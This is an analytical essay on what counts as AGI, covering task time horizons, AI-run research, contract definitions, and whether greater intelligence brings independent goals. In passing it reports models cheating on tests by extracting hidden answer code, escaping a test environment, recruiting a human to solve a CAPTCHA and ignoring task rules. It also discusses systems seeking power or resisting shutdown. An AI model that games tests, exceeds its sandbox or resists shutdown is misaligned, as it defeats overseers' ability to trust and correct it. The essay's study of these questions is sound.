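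An AI system with a 50% success rate can be reliable on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could leave the first group unsupervised if she knew in advance which tasks were in it, but otherwise she would have to check everything.

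Equal proportional increases in time horizon are not always equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons came as models passed through this range, so it may make progress look faster than it was.

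Cheating can also make a time horizon hard to interpret. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected such attempts more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. This behavior shows a sort of initiative, but it would give an employer good reason to keep supervising the system.

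The tasks are also easier than real jobs in several ways. They mostly involve software, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The people METR times are like new hires who don't know the project. The human employee already knows her company's billing system and could probably move it faster than they could, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon might not manage what she does in a day.

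METR has tried to make its tests more like real work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use rewards to train models on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as coding, but this is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether the work is good.

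Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons for real research than METR's chart suggests. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon for such work grew much more slowly between June and October than projections from the chart. This is a serious objection to using METR's figures to forecast unsupervised work, but a weaker one to the figures themselves, since METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real ones. Employees may also give agents harder assignments as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

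### How much AI research AI systems do

Companies also measure autonomy by how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, based on work in August, up from under 1% in February. The word "leads" somewhat overstates Claude's independence, because humans supervise this work. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work.

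In *Research acceleration*, from the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

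METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of this speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

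The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that people at Anthropic remained in control and mainly used AI models as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

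### AGI as a contract term

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, depended on the meaning of AGI. OpenAI said on a 2023 web page about its structure that its board would decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before then. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

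In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate $100 billion in profits. METR's overview lists this figure with another economic definition, 10% growth in world GDP, which it attributes to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has used a much lower bar. R&D World reports that he considers AGI already achieved if the test is whether an AI agent can create an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia.

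Profit is a poor measure of autonomy. A chatbot with enough subscribers could earn $100 billion, while a system that did every job perfectly would earn nothing if its developer gave it away.

The companies changed the contract in October 2025 to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to Exame (2026), Microsoft also secured rights until 2032 that it would previously have lost once AGI arrived. The panel would have reduced the conflict of interest, but its members would still have needed a definition to apply.

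In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause from their contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and that OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a limit. Neither term depends on how far the technology advances. The immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might break the existing contract. Exame adds that OpenAI no longer has any formal obligation to announce AGI. When OpenAI suggested in September that AGI might have arrived, Microsoft's rights no longer depended on whether it had.

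### Prices, uneven abilities and physical work

The economic value of a task depends on its price, and AI can change that price. Suppose a small economy spends £60 million a year on translation and £40 million on nursing. An AI system that outperforms people only at translation outperforms them at 60% of economically valuable work. If competition then cuts spending on translation to £6 million, the system's share falls to 6/46, or 13%, and it could stop being AGI by OpenAI's definition even if it translates as well as before.

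When measuring inflation, economists deal with a similar problem by fixing the weights of different goods at a chosen date. One could likewise define AGI by the work that was valuable in, for example, 2018. This would solve the problem with prices, although the answer would still depend on the date chosen.

Regulation can also prevent a capable system from earning money. If only licensed people may prescribe medicine, an AI system will earn nothing from prescriptions even if it is better than any doctor. This is a problem for the profit threshold but not for OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform people but not to replace them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used and when it affects society. They note that electricity raised productivity in American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began adopting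 it. AI may spread faster, but a system could still meet OpenAI's definition well before it had much effect on profits or growth.

Another objection is that AI abilities are very uneven, or "jagged". Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models on work in 11 valuable fields, and the best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the top scorer was Claude Opus 5.5 and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some of the other scores. Kan and colleagues left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few other sectors. That choice makes sense for tracking where AI will earn money first, but it makes the test less suitable for judging whether AI can do *most* valuable work.

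Uneven abilities matter more for automating jobs than for automating tasks. If every job consisted of ten tasks and a system could do nine of them, it could automate 90% of tasks without fully automating any job. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accepts that AGI's abilities will be uneven. He told an interviewer in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", and that he expected even AI's weakest abilities to be good enough within a couple of years for almost any intellectual task on a computer. This is a reasonable reply if the minimum is that high, since people have weaknesses too.

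Without supervision, however, even occasional failures can be expensive. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reported in November that its new model answered 62.5% of questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Someone would still need to check its answers to the rest. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in GDPx. A company might accept a system that sometimes fails to finish a job, but would be much more reluctant to let one work unsupervised if it often ignored instructions.

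Physical work is a problem for OpenAI's definition in particular. Plumbers, cooks and builders all do economically valuable work, but a language model can only explain how to rewire a house, not do it. METR avoids the problem by counting only non-physical work. Defenders of this choice can argue that intelligence is separate from physical ability, since an engineer who is paralysed is no less intelligent for it. But many jobs are hard to divide into physical and mental work. For example, a nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse while she is helping him out of bed.

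## Superintelligence and independent agency as separate properties

Definitions of AGI based on human minds or human jobs set their thresholds near human level, and superintelligence lies well above that level. Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly all domains, so a chess engine, which outperforms them in only one, doesn't qualify. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he suggested that it could be a mind that works like a human one but much faster, a combination of many smaller intellects, or a mind that thinks better than any person could. His definition doesn't require a superintelligence to have goals of its own.

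### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom also distinguished four types of system by what they would do for people. The table shows how each might help a hypothetical health ministry that wants to get rid of malaria.

| Type | What it does | How it might help with malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Explains how to make a better vaccine, then stops |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next one | Develops and distributes a vaccine when told to |
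| Sovereign | Acts on an open-ended mandate | Has a mandate to protect human health, and decides for itself to tackle malaria |
| Tool | Works like ordinary software, with no goals | Predicts how well a molecule will work when a researcher enters it |

All four could be equally intelligent. They could even contain the same model, as the chatbot and the AI agent can. The chatbot is rather like a weak oracle, and the AI agent like a weak genie.

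Bostrom argued that oracles, genies and sovereigns would ultimately make much the same things possible. The owner of an oracle could ask it how to build a genie, and the owner of a genie could order it to answer questions. In his view, the types differ mainly in the precautions they allow. People can keep an oracle in a sealed room and let out only its answers, but a genie has to act in the world. The types also overlap, since a genie with the command "keep the world free of malaria for ever" would be much like a sovereign.

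A sovereign has far more autonomy than an oracle, but it doesn't necessarily have independent agency, which requires at least one final goal that no one else set. If it pursues only the goal its designers intended to give it, it lacks independent agency, however powerful it is.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligent system that runs a factory and whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand human values fully without caring about them.

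Some philosophers object that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them, so it couldn't care only about paperclips. Bostrom replied that by "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He used Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man's preferences seem irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning to have his operations on Tuesdays. This reply defends the thesis by narrowing it, and leaves open whether a being that was wise as well as good at planning could care only about paperclips.

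The thesis doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would have final goals at all. It can be written as:

For almost any level of intelligence *I* and almost any final goal *G*, a system with both *I* and *G* is possible.

A different claim would be:

Every system with a high enough *I* has some final goal *G*.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. It doesn't imply that every intelligent system has a goal, so one can accept the thesis and either accept or reject this second claim.

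The thesis also doesn't specify who chooses the goal. The paperclip system got its goal from the people who built it for the factory, though they presumably didn't foresee what it would do. People who expect an obedient oracle and people who expect a machine with a will of its own can both accept the thesis. They disagree about whether systems tend to acquire goals as they become more capable, which is a separate question.

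### Four combinations of ability and independence

In this table, "high ability" means superintelligence, and "high independence" means having at least one final goal that no one else set.

| | Low independence | High independence |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | Chess engine | Bacterium |
| High ability | Oracle | Sovereign with a final goal that nobody intended |

The chess engine is in the "low ability" row because it is superhuman at only one thing. The human employee has high independence, and her ability is between the two rows. A sovereign that pursues only its designers' goal belongs with the oracle, despite its autonomy. A sovereign that ignored every later instruction would be harder to place, because its designers set its goal but the goal would no longer depend on them, much as a grown woman's honesty no longer depends on the father who taught it to her.

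Low ability with high independence is the hardest combination to find clear examples of. A cat is a better example than a bacterium. It wants to go outside although nobody gave it that goal, and it would do badly on nearly every task in an intelligence test. A bacterium fits only if it has goals, and on the standard theory of action it probably doesn't.

Weak AI systems with their own goals are rare because engineers have little reason to build them. Even a weak system can be useful if it does what people ask, but having its own goals mostly makes it a nuisance. The most likely examples are accidents, such as the game-playing system that was trained to reach a coin but instead learned to run to the right-hand end of the level.

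Independent agency might also come from evolution inside a computer. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), by the biologist Thomas Ray, describes Tierra, a simulated world that he started with a single program of 80 instructions. The program copied itself, sometimes with errors, and its descendants competed for memory and processor time. Parasites that Ray hadn't designed soon evolved. They had only 45 instructions and reproduced by using other programs' copying code. Each parasite ran its list of instructions, and would have gone on running it if copying had stopped working. A single parasite is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, under which an agent would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects.

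The same difficulty affects any very simple system, because the easier a system is to explain mechanically, the weaker the case that it has goals. Having a goal probably takes some minimum ability, so ability and independence are not completely separate at the bottom of the scale. Bostrom's "more or less" allows for this, because a very simple mind couldn't represent a very complicated goal. But it doesn't follow that every system far above the minimum has goals.

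### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) includes independence in his definition of AGI. He defines full AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, whose initials are A, G and I, and requires all three to match or exceed the best human level. Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, finds the term "human-level AI" too vague because people differ so much in what they can do.

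If each property can be high or low, there are eight combinations, and Aguirre wants to prohibit only the one in which all three are high. *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, gives examples of systems with one property: an auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Aguirre considers these the least troubling. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he thinks they will take a lot of effort to manage. He also wants developers of systems with all three to face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful.

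The AI agent with the week-long task has a fair amount of all three properties. Whether Aguirre's rule would prohibit it depends on how much counts as "high". He also has an intermediate category for systems that do most tasks at expert level with "significant but limited autonomy".

His use of "autonomy" is less clear. In the essay it means "independence of action", and full AGI would work without needing help or oversight. TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, a summary of an interview with him, describes it as the "ability to pursue goals independently", which could mean independent agency. The essay's meaning suits his purpose better, since a system can be hard to stop even if a person chose its goal.

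Aguirre also writes that the kind of superhuman general AI that companies are pursuing "would, by its very nature, have goals" and agency. He probably means only the systems that companies are trying to build, since he also recommends "smart and general passive 'oracles'" as a safer alternative. If the claim applied to all superhuman general AI, the other two properties would guarantee autonomy, and he would have no reason to list it separately.

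A table in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* requires full AGI to work "autonomously" but defines superintelligence only as far surpassing human abilities in all domains. Taken literally, these definitions would make a brilliant oracle that never acted by itself a superintelligence but not an AGI. Aguirre could answer that superintelligence is a step beyond full AGI and so must also be autonomous, but then an oracle could never be superintelligent, which contradicts Bostrom's use of the term.

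### Whether the danger needs both

Aguirre argues chiefly that the danger is gravest when a system has all three properties. One way to test this is to ask how much harm a system could do with great ability but no independence, or with independence but little ability.

An obedient system can do enormous harm if the wrong person controls it. Aguirre points out that a rich criminal could already hire chemists to make a new chemical weapon, but would have to find them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. An AI system with the same knowledge might need no persuading, and its lack of independence would make it more dangerous than human employees, who sometimes refuse. Governments also rely on people who sometimes refuse, and a ruler with the only obedient superintelligence might be impossible to overthrow.

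Aguirre's main safeguard is for people to keep making the important decisions and for autonomous systems to have guaranteed limits on what they can do, with a stated probability of failure and a justification for that number. This doesn't protect against a person who orders an obedient system to do harm. He therefore also proposes strong restrictions on which systems developers may release to the public, since users can usually remove the safety measures from a model they can download and modify.

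Independent systems with very little ability can be deadly too. The bacterium that causes plague killed perhaps a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and tuberculosis bacteria still kill more than a million people a year. These bacteria can't plan or understand anything, but they multiply on their own and don't respond to commands. An AI system that could copy itself quickly onto other people's computers wouldn't need to be very clever to do damage.

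These examples count against the idea that serious harm requires all three properties, though Aguirre doesn't quite claim that. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger, and says a tool isn't automatically safe. His claim is more convincing if it is about whether people could recover. The police can arrest a criminal who misuses an oracle, and doctors can treat plague because bacteria can't anticipate a new antibiotic, even though they evolve resistance to existing ones. A superintelligent system with its own goal could anticipate what people would try, and there would be no human owner to restrain. The ruler with a genie is still a problem for Aguirre's claim, because her subjects might be no more able to recover than if the genie had acted for itself.

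### How public language merges the two

Ability and independence are separate properties, but public discussion often conflates them. Musser observes that the idea of generality has recently merged with that of superhuman intelligence, and Agüera y Arcas similarly remarks that many people who say "AGI" mean superintelligence. If the human level is arbitrary, as Goertzel holds, there is no obvious boundary between the two. A person who hears that AGI has arrived may therefore imagine a sovereign, which acts independently, when a company has built something closer to a genie, which carries out commands.

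The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be done "safely and controllably". The signatories include the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). An introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. Neither the introduction nor the statement mentions autonomy or agents.

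However, the introduction contrasts superintelligence with AI "tools" and warns of a loss of control, which suggests that a superintelligence wouldn't just do as it was told. Aguirre's organisation had thus dropped one of his three properties within eight months. Read literally, the ban would cover a superintelligent oracle that only answered questions. That may be sensible, because a developer could quickly connect an oracle to a harness and let it act. But readers could easily conclude that high ability and independence are the same thing.

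The White House used the term differently on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of safeguards: internal controls, a team to check that these work, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of the four mentions autonomy. The closest is a commitment to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which covers one kind of unauthorised action, regardless of the model's goal.

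Donald Trump's executive order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, uses "Super Intelligence" as a new name for all AI. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and keeps the existing legal definition. *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls the change an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art".

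This definition sets no minimum level of ability, so the chess engine is probably a Super Intelligence, as is a good spam filter. A simple thermostat probably isn't, because the law also calls for a system to build and use a model of its surroundings. Because the law refers to "human-defined objectives", a sovereign that would pursue only goals no human had defined might not count as a Super Intelligence, although a court could well read the law less literally.

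The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition that reflects the abilities of current systems. It describes these systems as amplifying human ingenuity but doesn't mention their autonomy. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the legal definition. Trump announced in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). A binding rule could face a legal challenge on free-speech grounds. If it survived, companies might have to apply the term even to a spam filter, although the 2025 signatories had used it for a technology they wanted to ban.

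## Whether greater intelligence brings independent agency

Ability and independence are separate properties, but they might tend to occur together, as height and weight do. Several writers have argued that AI systems will become more like agents as they become more capable. Their arguments can support the claim that people will build AI systems to act in the world, that those systems will have goals of their own, or both. An AI agent that moves a billing system because a company told it to shows that people build AI to act, but not that AI has independent agency, because the company set the goal.

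### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that being good at long tasks and wanting things are almost the same property. His argument has roughly three steps:

1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. A system that succeeds anyway must keep finding new ways back towards the same outcome.
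3. A system that does this wants the outcome, in the sense that it behaves as if it did.

Soares uses "want" to describe what a system steers towards, without making any claim about feelings. In this sense, even a chess engine wants checkmate, because it steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent does.

The premise about obstacles is hard to deny. If a project has 20 steps and each can turn out in three ways, a complete advance plan would need about 3.5 billion branches (3²⁰). Deciding what to do after each result is far easier.

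There is also some evidence that success depends on adapting. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The result is preliminary, and stronger models tend to do better on almost every test, so the correlation is weak evidence that one ability depends on the other.

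Critics mostly dispute the step from persistence to wanting. If a system is equally good at working out which action would produce the most of X, whatever X is, a user can change what it pursues by changing the prompt, so it's odd to say that the system itself wants any particular X. Defenders of Soares reply that it does want X for as long as the prompt lasts, and that people can control what it wants. This dispute is partly about words, but it matters for independent agency because a goal that disappears when the user changes the prompt still depends on the user.

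Workers can also complete a long project when none of them cares about the final result. Suppose a manager checks an AI agent's work every hour for six months, and its developer trains it on her ratings. The agent might learn only to do things that look good to her within the hour, while she keeps track of the long-term aim. Companies already finish ten-year projects with staff who care mainly about this month's pay. But this arrangement takes a great deal of the manager's time, which a system that could manage the whole project would save.

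*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives two examples of models already taking initiative. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Both examples show systems getting round obstacles, but the models were apparently working on tasks that people had given them, so their initiative was in choosing subgoals.

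### Six features of goal-directed agency

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposed a more detailed account in 2020. He thought almost any behaviour counts as maximising something, so he looked instead at the abilities a system needs to pursue goals. He listed six, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies them to the chatbot and the AI agent from the test cases.

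| Feature | Meaning | Chatbot | AI agent with a week-long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Some, since it can describe itself | More, since it must keep track of its own changes |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | Within a reply | Over days |
| Consequentialism | Chooses plans by the value of their outcomes | Little | Largely, within the rules it has |
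| Scale | Takes account of effects far away and far in the future | Little | One company, for a week or so |
| Coherence | Works as a unified whole towards one plan | Low across conversations | Fairly high, with lapses |
| Flexibility | Changes its plans as circumstances change | Only when a user responds | High |

The AI agent has more of every feature than the chatbot, even if both contain the same language model. Much of the difference comes from the harness and the length of the task, not from greater intelligence. Ngo worries about systems that would care about outcomes across the world and over decades, and the AI agent falls furthest short of them in scale.

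Ngo argued that agency develops only if training selects for it, rather than simply emerging from intelligence. The human visual system, for example, does very sophisticated processing without pursuing goals. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that abilities people find hard are often easy for machines and vice versa. Scientific research might therefore be easier to automate than desires, which evolved in animals long before anyone did science.

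Ngo also gave reasons to expect agency to arise. Humans developed general intelligence while pursuing goals in an open-ended environment, and a developer who trains AI in a similar environment will reward systems that plan well over long periods. This argument has become more relevant since 2020 because developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, which selects for planning and flexibility. Ngo's claim that agency won't arise without selection may still be true, but it is less reassuring now that such selection is taking place.

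None of the six features concerns who set the goal. A system could have all of them to a superhuman degree and use them only to do what its owner wants.

### Whether agents will beat tools

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool instead of an agent. Both would calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent would then carry out that action, while a tool would only display it, as Google Maps displays a route that the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought that most software already works as a tool and that people should expect AGI to do so too.

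Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. One is economic. If a person has to approve every action, she limits how much a faster AI can speed up the work. Let *h* be the share of the original time that the person takes, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

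Suppose a job takes ten hours, including two that a manager spends checking and approving the work. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the job takes 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Without the manager's two hours, it would take 48 minutes. Even an infinitely fast AI could make the job only five times as fast if the manager still spent two hours on it. As the AI improves, the company therefore has more to gain by removing her from the process.

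She might not even prevent many mistakes. Branwen writes that human players in "advanced chess" at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. They gradually let the computer take over the play, and from about 2007 human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more of the games.

The other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point among 1,024 possible temperatures. If it picks the temperature for each test, it can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests, whereas with random temperatures it would need about 1,500 tests on average. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had reached.

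Branwen defines an agent very broadly here, including a network that decides which part of an image to examine and a program that picks its next training example. A system can make these choices well without having goals beyond the experiment, and a person can carry out the tests it suggests. Branwen also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions. This is true of the best possible agent, but he acknowledges that it assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

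*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool may recommend being made an agent. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan will make good use of her resources, and the tool is one of the best she has. The best plan could therefore be to let the tool act. The tool would only be recommending this, and she could refuse, though she will be tempted to accept if the plan is good.

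### What developers have shipped since 2024

Branwen's economic prediction has held up well. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. OpenAI released a similar agent for using websites in January 2025, and both companies introduced programming agents later that year. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the obvious explanation, that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Companies now want to sell agents that can do tasks such as a week-long programming job, which would have been far beyond the chatbots of 2023.

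The stronger prediction that tools will disappear has less support. Chatbots are still very popular, and biologists find AlphaFold useful even though it only predicts the shapes of proteins. People are also still involved in much of the work that agents do, and OpenAI's automated research intern needed frequent human intervention. This may mean that the agents aren't good enough yet, in which case Branwen would expect the interventions to become rarer.

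The same commercial pressure gives companies little reason to build systems with final goals of their own. A customer who pays for a new billing database wants a persistent and resourceful agent, but she gains nothing if it has other goals of its own. Competition is therefore good evidence that people will build AI to act, but its direct effect, if anything, is to discourage independent agency. It could still promote independent agency indirectly, by encouraging training methods that produce unintended goals.

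### Coherence and exploitable choices

Another argument for goal-directedness starts from decision theory. Suppose someone prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Vienna and Vienna to Rome, and will pay £1 to exchange a ticket for one she prefers. If she starts with a ticket to Rome, a travel agent can sell her Vienna, then Paris, then Rome again. She has then spent £3 and holds the same ticket she started with. Philosophers call this a money pump.

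The usual way to avoid such losses is to maximise expected utility. An agent gives each outcome a number *u*, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest value of

*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The argument from coherence is then:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility is liable to make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.
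2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid such choices.
3. They will therefore act as if they were maximising expected utility.
4. Systems that do this are goal-directed.

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), attacked the last step. He showed that any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, and *a* the system's next action. Then define

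*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets the maximum at every step by doing whatever it does. A robot that only twitches and a thermostat both maximise this function perfectly. We therefore cannot tell whether an AI system is goal-directed in the ordinary sense from the fact that it maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness has the same problem if the observer chooses a function like this one.

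*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. A utility function that fits random twitches has to be about as long as a list of the twitches, while "win the game" is short and describes a great deal of chess play. That still leaves the question of whether advanced AI systems will have simple goals, which avoiding money pumps doesn't guarantee.

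In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace replied that coherence arguments apply to the preferences a system really has, not to ones an observer invents to fit its behaviour. The traveller with the three tickets has a reason to drop her preference for Vienna over Rome, because she will then behave differently and stop losing money. This is a good reply for a system that already has conflicting preferences about outcomes and can revise them. It doesn't show that a system with no such preferences would acquire any.

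In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argued against the first premise instead. Its defenders often cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. But the theorem doesn't involve exploitation. One of its axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

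Thornley points out that an agent may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may not prefer either. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra dollar with the egg would make her prefer the egg. If it doesn't, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

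Someone could exploit such a person by offering her two swaps. She starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. She had no preference against either swap, yet she has lost a dollar. She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she won't accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album. Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences, and never makes it act against a preference. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

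Some readers complain that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since various theorems connect avoiding certain losses with some kind of consistency. They can keep using the term and still accept his main point, that an advanced system might avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. This possibility could be useful in practice. Thornley later proposed training AI agents to have preferential gaps between being shut down early and late, so that they wouldn't give anything up to influence when shutdown happens.

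Shah did not rule out that people might build goal-directed systems for other reasons. If developers reward a system for producing certain results, they may give it the preferences about outcomes that the argument from coherence assumes. The reason to expect the system to have goals would then be its training rather than a theorem about rational choice.

### Instrumental convergence

Much of the concern about goal-directed AI comes from Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. For example, a system that makes paperclips and a system that looks for cures for cancer both have to stay switched on to continue their work.

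A simple calculation shows why staying on is often useful to a system. Suppose being switched off leads to one outcome, and staying on lets the system choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, staying on is better in three cases out of four. With 99 other outcomes, it is better in 99 cases out of 100. Turner and colleagues proved more general results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). These results are about possible goals, but training doesn't pick goals at random.

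Some goals give a system very little reason to seek power:

| Final goal | Reason to avoid being switched off | Reason to gather resources |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the billing system running for ever | Permanent | Strong, since more backups and money always help |
| Move the billing system by Friday | Until the work is finished | Limited to what the job needs |
| Do whatever the manager currently wants | Only if she wants it to stay on | Only if she wants it to have them |
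| Never delete a customer's record oneself | None | None |

Ngo similarly argues that instrumental convergence is dangerous when a system's goals are large enough to benefit from a lot of power and the system recognises this and acts on it, even if the results are extreme. An AI system might also seek power for its own sake, or gain it without trying because people hand it over.

Instrumental convergence produces subgoals, so it doesn't by itself give a system independent agency. An AI that resisted its owners to keep their billing system running forever would still be pursuing the goal they gave it. That could be a disaster, but it would be caused by a badly chosen goal rather than by the AI having a will of its own.

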